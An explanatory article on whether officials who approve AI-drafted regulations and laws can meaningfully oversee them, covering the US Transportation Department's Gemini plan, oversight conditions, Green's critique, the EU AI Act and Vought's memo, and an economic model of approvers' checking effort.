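# Human oversight of AI-drafted policy when the approving officials cannot judge the draft

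## How policy is drafted and approved, and where AI now does the drafting

Human oversight of AI-drafted policy means having a person approve a regulation, bill, ordinance or policy paper that an AI system wrote in whole or in part. Governments have begun to draft these documents with large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that write in response to instructions, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These governments usually promise that an official will approve the result. The promise matters because approval turns a document into a rule people must obey. The approver is the minister, agency head or council whose decision gives the text its force. How much protection approval gives depends on who the approver is and whether they can tell a good draft from a bad one.

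Even before language models, officials seldom wrote the policies they approved. Civil servants, contractors and lobbyists drafted them, and governments had a series of other people check the drafts for mistakes before approval. The number of people who check a draft varies considerably by setting.

### A federal regulation

US agencies write regulations under powers that Congress gives them by statute. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) describes the default procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal and explains it, takes public comments (sometimes hundreds of thousands), and then issues a final rule with a detailed justification, often hundreds of pages long. People who object can ask a court to strike the rule down.

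Agencies do most of the checking internally, before the public sees anything. The U.S. Department of Transportation's steps are unusually easy to follow because it wrote them into federal regulations in April 2026. Under its *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a branch of the department, such as its highway safety agency, normally starts with a short request that states the need for the rule, its legal authority and its likely economic effect. A task force of senior officials decides whether the idea goes forward. Staff in the branch then write the draft and its economic analysis. A "Regulatory Quality Officer" reads it for plain language and technical soundness, and the branch's lawyers read it for legal sufficiency.

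The draft next goes to the Secretary's offices, which usually include policy, budget, public affairs, governmental affairs and the general counsel. They should comment or concur within seven calendar days, and the branch should resolve their comments within fourteen. The general counsel then sends the Secretary a package asking for approval. If the rule is "significant", for instance because it would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, it also goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. After the public comment period, the final rule goes through much the same process.

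By the time the Secretary of Transportation signs a rule, half a dozen or more offices have seen the text. The Secretary is unlikely to be an expert on pipeline corrosion or brake design, and probably works from a summary and a list of who has concurred. The Secretary mostly knows that other people have checked the rule.

### A statute and a city ordinance

A bill in Congress starts with a member's idea, which may come from a constituent, an agency or a lobbyist. The member's aides explain it to nonpartisan lawyers (in the House, the Office of the Legislative Counsel), who turn it into statutory language. If a committee takes the bill up, it may hold hearings and then amend the text in a session called a markup. Committee staff write a report, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president.

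A legislature has hundreds of approvers, and how much they know about a bill varies widely. The sponsor usually understands its purpose well but its wording less well. Committee members and their staff may understand both. Most other members rely on a summary, the advice of party leaders and the word of colleagues they trust. A legislature has an advantage over a department because some of its members want the bill to fail, which gives them a reason to look for flaws in it.

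City ordinances have the shortest chain of drafting and approval. In many US cities, an elected council hires a professional manager to run the administration. Department staff or the manager's office write the ordinance, the city attorney reviews its legal form, and the manager puts it on the council's agenda with a staff report that explains it and recommends a vote. Council members are often part-time and may have no staff of their own. They may see the final text only a few days before the vote. California, for example, requires cities to post the agenda at least 72 hours before a regular meeting. Councils often pass routine items in a single vote without discussion, so the author and the attorney may be the only people who have read every line of a routine ordinance. If a language model wrote it, the only human readers may be the attorney and the person who prompted the model.

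### What a language model does when asked for a draft

A language model writes a draft one short piece of text at a time. It uses the request and any attached documents to calculate which pieces are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, thousands of times for a long document. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of human writing, followed by further training that favours helpful answers. Because each pick is partly random, the same request can produce different drafts.

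Suppose an official asks for a proposed rule on how often railroads must inspect freight-car brakes. The model was trained on many published rules, so it readily produces the headings, the statement of need, the citation of legal authority and the paragraph on costs. But the number of cars affected, the price of an inspection and the accident record have to come from documents that the official supplies or the system looks up. If those facts are missing, the model can still write a plausible sentence in their place.

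Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay for lawyers by the same author, explains what this means for agencies. A text's plausibility is only loosely related to its accuracy. Models are better with concepts that many people have written about than with specific facts that nobody has given them. They also tend to follow the user's lead, so a request for reasons to repeal a rule will probably produce those reasons and may not produce a warning that the rule works. Ascher thinks that looking up sources and giving better instructions can reduce these problems, but he cautions that judgments about model quality quickly become outdated.

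### The Department of Transportation's Gemini plan

The department whose clearance steps appear above has the most ambitious drafting plan known in the US government. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using department records, notes from a leadership meeting and interviews with six staff members.

In December 2025 the department held a demonstration for more than 100 employees, including division heads, senior lawyers and rule writers. Daniel Cohen, an agency lawyer, had told colleagues that they would see tools to "help us do our job better and faster". According to one person who attended, the presenter said that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled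 that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

A published rule consists of a long preamble, which explains and justifies the rule, and the regulatory text, which is the law itself. If this account, which rests on one person's memory, is right, Gemini had produced the explanation for a rule but not the rule. That also makes the 80% to 90% figure hard to interpret. It may well be true as a share of the words in a typical notice, but the rest could include most of the decisions, such as who must do what, by when, and with which exceptions.

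Staff remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". He didn't seem very worried that the model might invent things, because he expected employees to catch the errors. One staff member concluded that their job would be "to proofread this machine product".

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, put the aim more bluntly at a January meeting. According to the notes, he said the department did not need perfect rules, or even very good ones. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone." He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and thought this feasible because getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. Under the department's procedures, Zerzan's office reviews each rule and asks the Secretary to approve it, so he is one of the last people responsible for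 catching an inadequate draft.

The 30-day target is also hard to meet under the procedures that the department adopted three months later. The Secretary's offices have up to seven days to comment, and resolving their comments can take up to fourteen more. If both steps take the full time, nine days remain for the task force's decision, the writing, the economic analysis, the legal review and the Secretary's approval, and the task force's working group meets with each branch only about once a month. The target is still possible, because these steps can finish early and a senior official can waive the opening ones. But producing a draft in 20 minutes shortens only the writing stage, so to reach 30 days the department would have to shorten the checking as well.

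Several staff members who saw the demonstration were alarmed. They told ProPublica that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and court decisions, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the department, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. The department also had fewer people to correct the drafts, after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump's return to office.

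The department's progress on the plan is less clear. One staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. Neither the department nor the press appears to have identified that rule since, so outsiders cannot compare its quality with that of an ordinary rule. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". The reporting is good evidence of what the department's leaders wanted, but it gives much less evidence of what Gemini has written.

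Later documents show the department still expanding its use of AI, with some conditions. An AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) makes "Use AI when appropriate" the default. When AI contributes to a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. Taken at face value, this clause answers part of the staff's complaint because it requires the reviewer to be qualified, but the policy's definitions do not cover what makes an employee qualified. The posted text has August 26, 2026 at the top, but its effective-date line still reads "JULY XX, 2026".

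The department also uses AI after it publishes a proposal. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of a Bloomberg report, describes a system there that sorts public comments by category and sentiment. An agency could therefore use AI both to write a proposal and to summarise the public's response to it.

### Other drafters in Washington and the states

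The Treasury has also reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents, according to Ascher. A presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office once led by Elon Musk, leaked in 2025. Its goal was to eliminate half of all federal regulations, and ProPublica quotes its slogan, "Writing is automated". That effort produced SweetREX, which Skerry describes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* as a tool meant to find rules to cut, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. Skerry, who writes for Public Citizen, which opposes the unfettered use of AI in rulemaking, reports that the housing department has not said whether it deployed the tool. But a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, refers to its use by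 both the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Drafting is less centralised in Congress. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, with reporting by *The Washington Post*, found aides using chatbots for speeches, hearing questions and amendments. House guidance lets AI help write a bill but not finalise it. In summer 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of a defence bill amendment that contained a time-stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna pointed out that nothing about it was illegal. However, many members may read only the summary of an amendment when hundreds are on file.

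House conservatives have also built a specialised tool, the "Byrd Bot", which sifts documents and generates budget legislation that fits the Senate's Byrd Rule. Under that rule, provisions in certain fast-tracked bills must affect the budget. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the tool helped produce a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts.

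In July 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin's Executive Order 51 launched an AI review of the state's existing regulations and guidance documents to find passages that contradict statute, duplicate one another or could be shorter. An agency must still amend a regulation to act on the tool's findings. Abigail Spanberger inherited the programme when she succeeded Youngkin in January 2026.

### The United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom

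The United Arab Emirates has given AI a more central role. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services in one system, track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. At the launch, the government forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In June 2025 the government announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The country's assembly, the Federal National Council, can recommend changes to a bill but cannot block it, so the cabinet's own officials have to do most of the checking.

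British ministers have been more cautious. Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants announced in January 2025, mostly helps officials read. One tool, Parlex, searches past debates so that officials can judge how members of Parliament may react to a policy. Another, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and was first used live on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures. In October 2025 the UK government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, about eleven times as long as the sorting took.

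### How many public employees use AI

Use of AI in government is now common, although the available figures give little information about drafting. In Gallup surveys of US public-sector employees, reported by Smart Cities Dive in March 2026, the share who used AI at least a few times a year rose from 17% in the second quarter of 2023 to 43% in the last quarter of 2025. The share who used it daily or several times a week rose from 10% to 21%. Only 37% said their organisation had a clear AI strategy. Among all US workers, 52% used AI at work in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), and the public-sector share has probably risen since 2025 too.

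Agencies' own lists show the same growth. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 reporting agencies for 2025, so the totals depend somewhat on who counts and how. A "use" in these lists can range from a translation tool to a system that drafts regulations.

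### The case for AI drafting

Officials most often defend AI drafting on the grounds of speed, and the argument is strong for an administration that wants to deregulate. An agency generally has to write a new regulation to repeal an old one, which typically takes a year (Government Executive, 2025). An administration that hopes to repeal thousands of rules will not have enough people to write the new ones.

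Cost matters most where the work is high-volume and tedious, such as sorting public comments. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. Language software now sorts them quickly and, in his view, rather effectively.

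Using AI to draft legislation is most understandable when legislators have nobody else to ask. South Dakota's legislators have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator there, told reporters that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. Without it, a legislator in her position might rely on a lobbyist's draft or not write the bill at all. People familiar with the U.S. House's operations told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the executive branch is adopting AI tools fast, and that Congress cannot oversee it well if it falls behind.

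Ascher, who is sharply critical of the Transportation plan, accepts much of this. He expects a future administration to have a lot of work and fewer people to do it, and he thinks language models can survey the literature, set out competing views, argue against a proposal and improve its prose, much as a diligent junior lawyer would. But he thinks agencies should generate no more text than their staff have time to evaluate. The Transportation plan starts instead with the number of rules that Gemini can produce. Hulse has a different problem. She finds the tool so useful because she is short of staff, but that shortage also leaves her with few people to check what it writes.

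## What makes human oversight meaningful

An official's approval of an AI-written draft takes effect whether or not the official looked for mistakes in it. Human oversight is meaningful when the reviewer is able to find the draft's faults and willing to act on them. The reviewer needs the power to refuse or change the draft, information about how it was produced, the competence to judge it, enough time, and a motive to look for faults.

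### How each condition can fail

Any of these can be missing while the other four are in place. The United Arab Emirates' Federal National Council, for example, lacks power. Its members can only recommend changes to a bill, even if they had a month to study it and understood it fully.

A city attorney may have the power to send an ordinance back, a good knowledge of municipal law and a free week, but still lack the information she needs to review it. If nobody tells her that a language model wrote the staff report, she will probably check the legal wording and trust the traffic figures, because she assumes that somebody in public works counted the cars.

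The US Secretary of Transportation can reject any rule, ask how staff wrote it and take as long as needed to review it, but those powers don't help a Secretary who can't tell a safe interval between brake inspections from an unsafe one. A retired engineer on a city council may have the competence to judge a drainage ordinance, but she can't use it if the text arrives three days before the meeting with 400 pages of other business.

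Reviewers also need a motive to find faults, and this condition is the easiest to overlook. The Transportation Department's general counsel has a staff of lawyers and access to the people who prompt Gemini, and he can hold up a weak draft. But every fault his office finds makes his 30-day target harder to meet.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list. It holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowledge of the situation), self-control and intentions that fit the job. The five conditions used here split the knowledge requirement into information, competence and time, because a government can lack any one of these separately and would fix each lack differently. Self-control matters most for someone who must stay alert while a machine runs, and less for someone who reads a document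 over several days. The paper also allows the required knowledge and power to vary with context, which seems right, since judging a change to a park's opening hours takes less expertise than judging a brake standard.

Governments will find it hard to motivate overseers through rules. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into how jobs affect the people who do them, suggests making oversight work more satisfying so that people want to do it well. It acknowledges that this may not help with overseers who have conflicting interests. For example, an official who has promised to issue a policy by Friday has an interest in approving the draft quickly.

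### Sign-off, accountability and democratic control

Sign-off, the formal act of approval, is one of three things often mistaken for oversight. A signature shows only that somebody signed. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring human involvement without having the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

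Accountability after the fact means that someone answers for a bad rule once it exists, as when a court strikes it down or voters remove the minister. The prospect of this can give an approver a motive to examine the draft beforehand, but it can't supply the other conditions, because a minister who fears a lawsuit may still be unable to follow the cost model.

Democratic control concerns whether a government should use AI for a task at all, and it can exist without oversight of the drafts. A council could vote to allow AI drafting after a long public debate and then pass every AI-written ordinance unread. Another council might examine each ordinance line by line but never discuss whether to use the tools, which would be oversight without democratic control.

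### The argument that approval adds no check

The case against relying on sign-off has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The approver cannot evaluate the draft's content.
2. Someone who cannot evaluate content cannot find its faults unaided.
3. Nothing else in the process finds them.
4. So approval adds no check, though it still assigns blame.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that the approver personally finds nothing. Premise 3 matters because an approver can act on what other people find. A Secretary who refuses to sign until the brake engineers agree adds a real check without understanding brakes, because the refusal forces the department to deal with the engineers' objections.

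Premise 1 is rarely true of a whole draft. A minister who can't judge a cost estimate can usually judge whether the government wants the policy, and choosing between competing aims is a large part of a minister's job. But the minister makes that choice from a summary, and if the legal text does something different, the minister approves a policy they didn't choose.

Premise 2 is weakest for faults that take no expertise to spot. Anyone can use a search engine to discover that a cited report doesn't exist, or check a total with a calculator. The premise is much stronger for a draft that is internally consistent and well sourced but wrong about the subject.

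Premise 3 depends most on the setting. It is often false for a major federal rule but may well be true for a routine city ordinance. Even a long chain of reviewers can give false assurance, since each office may assume that another checked the costs.

The conclusion's last clause, about blame, raises a problem of fairness. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how decision support affects overseers' sense of responsibility, starts from the usual philosophical view that people are responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the situation well enough. An approver who signs a draft they can't judge meets only the first requirement. In the study's drone-crash experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. If approvers react the same way, making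 them answerable for drafts they can't judge may do little to make them more careful.

The proposed remedies can also be sorted by which premise of the argument they target. Appointing better-qualified approvers, or sending them fewer and shorter drafts, targets premise 1. AI-assisted review targets the word "unaided" in premise 2. So does disclosure, because an approver who knows which passages a model wrote can ask better questions about them. Expert review targets premise 3, as do records that let outsiders trace a claim to its source. It is less clear which premise a ban on AI drafting targets. A ban may produce more careful drafts, but approvers may be no better at judging text written by a human.

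### Green's study of human oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the most direct test of these promises against research. Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are about risk-scoring tools used in US criminal justice and child welfare.

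Green found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize human discretion, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions, which requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, as a Washington State law on facial recognition does. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green identified three elements they have in common. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm's output.

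Green's main criticism is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Discretion often fails too. Judges in several US jurisdictions overrode risk scores mainly to detain people whom the tool had recommended releasing. Even requiring "meaningful" oversight has problems, because explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong) persists after training.

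He also argues that promising oversight is itself harmful, because it makes flawed systems look safe and shifts blame away from the people who chose them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers for how they had used it, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

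The pattern may look different in policy drafting, where the final approver is usually senior. But if a Transportation Department rule fails, the employee who validated the AI's output is easier to blame than the officials who wanted a draft in 20 minutes.

Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the algorithm is reliable. It would also have to produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, ideally from experiments with the staff who would do the job. Until an agency has that evidence, Green would assume that the oversight doesn't work. Once the agency has made its case, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval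 before they use surveillance technology.

Under his framework, AI drafting is hard to justify. He thinks algorithms are better suited to pure prediction than to decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations, and writing policy is mostly balancing. He would leave tasks that need a lot of discretion primarily or solely to humans, even if the algorithm is trustworthy, unless rigorous research shows that adding the algorithm helps.

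### How far Green's criticisms carry over

Green's evidence mostly concerns a different task, in which people receive a score or a match about one individual and must accept or reject it. An official approving a policy receives a text that includes reasons, can check one part at a time and can send it back for changes. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That may be true of predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested, but confirming that a cited study exists is far easier than writing a regulation. His findings should apply better to predictions within a draft, such as an estimate of what a rule will cost.

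Some evidence is also less bleak. Green cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question and points to promising methods, such as asking people for a preliminary judgment before they see the machine's. The approach in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also suggests that the failures may come from missing conditions. The elements Green found in the "meaningful" policies don't include time or motive, so a reviewer could satisfy all of them while rushed and indifferent. This is a fair point, but it doesn't establish that reviewers succeed when all five conditions hold.

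Green's alternative has its own weakness because it asks a council or the public to approve a technical report. A council that can't judge an AI-written ordinance may be no better at judging an experiment on how well staff review AI-written ordinances. Still, judging one system is less work than judging hundreds of drafts, and a council could hire an expert to do it. This advantage shrinks if the vendor replaces the model every few months and the agency has to repeat its tests.

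Green's strongest point is that an agency that cites human review as its reason for trusting an AI system should be able to show that the review works. This argument doesn't depend on any experiment. The Transportation Department expected its staff to catch Gemini's errors, but there is no sign in the public reporting that it measured how many they catch.

### What current rules demand

Three recent sets of rules show how governments define the reviewer's job. None was written specifically for AI-drafted policy, and only some apply to it.

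The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and *Article 26* (European Commission) adds duties for the organisations that use them. In the United States, Russell Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (June 16, 2026) explains what counts as human review of AI output in the state's work.

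| Condition | Article 14 and Article 26 | Vought's memo | Oregon's form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Overseers can disregard or reverse the output and stop the system | Human intervention "suitable" for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Reviewer approves release |
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Testing and an impact assessment before use | Good systems give clear citations and traceable sources |
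| Competence | Necessary competence and training | Periodic training specific to the system | Agency states who may review, with no set qualification |
| Time | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Motive | Awareness of automation bias | A named official signs to accept the risk | Reviewer accepts personal responsibility |

The clearest gap is time for review. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers, which, read generously, could include a manageable workload, but none of the three sets a minimum review period or limits how much one person may approve. The provisions on motive are also weak. Knowing about automation bias doesn't make reviewers want to look for errors, and accepting responsibility motivates them only if they expect someone to discover the faults.

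Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets its start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if their design changes significantly.

Even then, Article 14 probably won't apply to policy drafting. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of uses in Annex III as exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it. The closest entries cover tools that help courts and arbitrators interpret or apply the law, and tools meant to influence elections. So a system that drafts a judge's ruling is high-risk, but one that drafts the statute the judge applies is not on the list. This is odd, because a faulty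 statute can affect far more people than a faulty ruling. But the guidelines don't let a company take a system out of the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer, which closes the loophole that Green found in bans on "solely" automated decisions.

Vought's memo is more open to interpretation. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health and safety. A brake rule affects safety, but it is less clear whether Gemini's text is a principal basis for the rule or only a write-up of what officials had already decided. The definition seems to fit if the inspection interval came from the model and nobody reconsidered it, but not if staff chose the interval and used the model to tidy the prose. A human signature doesn't determine the answer, because the memo allows a high-impact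 finding with or without human oversight.

An agency can easily decide that drafting falls outside the definition of high-impact AI. The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, from controlling traffic systems to deciding on benefits, but writing rules or policy isn't among them. Officials who exempt a use in one of those categories must give written reasons, but this duty doesn't cover drafting tools. Agencies can also exempt small pilots, and a chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memo separately requires every agency to write a generative AI policy with adequate safeguards and oversight, which covers drafting whether or not it is high-impact, but each agency decides what those safeguards are.

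Oregon's form is the most likely of the three to cover an ordinary policy draft, because it refers to AI output in general. The reviewer must confirm that the output is factually correct and appropriate, and be willing to stand behind it. For low-risk internal uses, the reviewer scans the text and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as dates, amounts, citations and conclusions. Higher-risk uses need more detailed review requirements. The form is concrete about what to check, but it lets many agencies meet the requirement through approvals they already give, such as signing off a document. Its final test is whether the reviewer can honestly say, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that," which a confident novice could say about a draft full of errors.

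### Three test cases

Suppose an AI system drafts a 200-page rule that lets railroads inspect freight-car brakes less often. The draft cites real accident figures, but they leave out trains on steep mountain routes, where brakes wear fastest.

A brake engineer has five minutes to approve the draft rule. She finds the new interval a little long, but the justification sounds reasonable. She would spot the missing routes if she opened the data, but she has no time to, though five minutes might have been enough for a one-page draft. She has all the competence that Article 26 requires, and her quick look resembles the scan that Oregon accepts for low-risk documents, but she hasn't meaningfully overseen this rule.

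A lawyer who knows nothing about railroads has a week to review a draft railroad rule. He confirms that the sources exist, rechecks the arithmetic and notices that the legal text omits an exception promised in the preamble. He would probably never think to ask about mountains on his own, but a week is long enough to call three engineers. If one of them raises the problem and he holds the rule back, the oversight was meaningful even though he never became an expert. The definition of meaningful oversight should therefore include expertise that an approver can get from others. But if the engineers disagree, he has to decide whom to believe without being able to judge their reasons.

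The last reviewer is an engineer with plenty of time but no authority to reject the draft. She finds the missing routes on her second day and writes a memo about them, but the Secretary signs the rule anyway. Her review was expert, but Article 14 would not count her as an overseer because she can't override the output. Vought's memo gives a similar role to the independent reviewer of an impact assessment, whose comments must go to the official who accepts the risk. Such a reviewer can still affect the decision if that official reads the comments and has a reason to act on them. The Secretary would have a much stronger reason if the engineer's memo were public and a court could ask why the department ignored it.

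## Why approvers check less when drafts are cheap

An approver who could judge a draft may still decide not to. Careful reading takes effort, which is less worthwhile when most drafts turn out to be fine. Economists analyzed this choice in the 1990s, mostly for companies, and their analysis applies with a few changes to a minister whose department drafts policy with a language model.

### Formal and real authority

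*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the boss will usually do better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess at an alternative. The subordinate then has real authority without the right to decide. By Aghion and Tirole's account, a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

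*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI that supports managers. It argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. If Gemini offers the US Secretary of Transportation three possible intervals between brake inspections, the Secretary chooses among them and probably never considers a fourth.

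### A model of the approver's choice

In a simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a drafter has a workable proposal with probability e, and a workable proposal suits the approver with probability a. A proposal is worth B to her if it suits her and nothing otherwise. While the drafter works, she studies the subject, and with probability E she learns enough to judge. Studying reduces her payoff by cE²/2, so each further increase in E takes away more than the last. If she learns enough, she gets the policy she wants, worth B. Otherwise she accepts whatever the drafter offers, because it may suit her and can't make her worse off.

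Her expected payoff is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eaB − cE²/2

The first term covers the case where she has learned enough to judge. The middle term covers the case where she accepts blindly and happens to get something suitable. A small increase in E gains her B(1 − ea) per unit, because an informed approver gets B for certain and an uninformed one gets it only with probability ea. The same increase costs her cE per unit. Her best effort is where the gain equals the cost:

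E = B(1 − ea)/c

As the drafter gets better, ea approaches 1 and she has less to gain from checking.

Now set B and c to 1 and a to 0.8, so that four in five proposals suit her. Suppose a human drafter produces something workable half the time, and a language model always does. The last column of the table adds a penalty, explained below.

| | Human drafter (e = 0.5) | AI drafter (e = 1) | AI drafter, and a bad approval costs the approver 2 |
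| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking effort, E | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of approving an unsuitable proposal | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Approver's expected payoff | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The chance of approving an unsuitable proposal, (1 − E)e(1 − a), quadruples with the AI drafter. It doubles because there are twice as many proposals to approve, and doubles again because the approver now lets through 80% of the unsuitable ones instead of 40%. She ends up with a suitable policy more often than before (84% of the time, up from 76%) and works less for it, so she isn't being careless. She could honestly say in a survey that AI had improved her job.

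### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The quadratic formula for effort is a simplification. Aghion and Tirole assume only that each increase in certainty takes more effort than the last, and the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact curve. They also let the drafter choose how hard to work. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts in less effort, so a boss can gain by being too busy to interfere. This argument for light supervision doesn't apply to a language model, which won't write a worse draft because an official rejected the last one, but it may still apply to the staff who prompt the model.

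Timing matters more, because the approver's effort falls from 0.6 to 0.2 only if she studies the subject before she knows whether a proposal is coming. If she waits for the proposal before deciding how hard to look, her best level of effort is B(1 − a)/c, which is 0.2 with either drafter. On this reading, easier drafting mostly removes preparation, such as the options a minister's office develops in case the department proposes nothing. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. When a draft takes 20 minutes, hardly anyone can prepare before it arrives. Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss investigates less when a decision is urgent, and doesn't investigate at all if she trusts the drafter enough.

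The model also lets an informed approver choose her own policy, whereas many real approvers can only say yes or no. If unsuitable ordinances are useless but harmless, a council member who can only veto has no reason to check drafts, because she gains nothing by rejecting a bad one. She has a reason to check only if bad ordinances do harm that she cares about. In that case, she should check more when there are more drafts of the same quality, and less only when the drafts get better.

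### Who pays for a bad approval

In the first two columns of the table, a bad approval costs the approver nothing except the good policy she might have had. Suppose instead that each one costs her 2, perhaps because she loses a court case or an election. Checking now also protects her from that loss, and her best effort becomes:

E = [B(1 − ea) + 2e(1 − a)]/c

With the AI drafter this comes to 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.6, the same effort as before. She still makes twice as many bad approvals as she did with the human drafter, because she receives twice as many proposals.

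If the loss of 2 falls on the public instead, the approver has no reason to change anything. Moving to the AI drafter raises her own payoff by 0.24. It also raises the chance of a bad approval by 0.12, which adds an expected public loss of 0.24, so the gain and the harm cancel exactly. If a bad approval does more harm than 2, the approver and the public together would be better off with the slower human drafter, but she considers only her own gain. A faulty brake rule could easily harm the public more than twice as much as a good one benefits the official who signs it.

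*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds a similar problem in a more detailed model, where a worker can do a task herself, hand it to AI, or hand it over and check the result. The model assumes that the institution has more at stake than the worker does. Workers who are bad at spotting errors then hand over too much, even though they are acting rationally, and a better AI can lower the quality of their work by leading them to stop doing it themselves. A slight improvement in the AI can abruptly move a worker from doing the whole task herself to handing it over unchecked.

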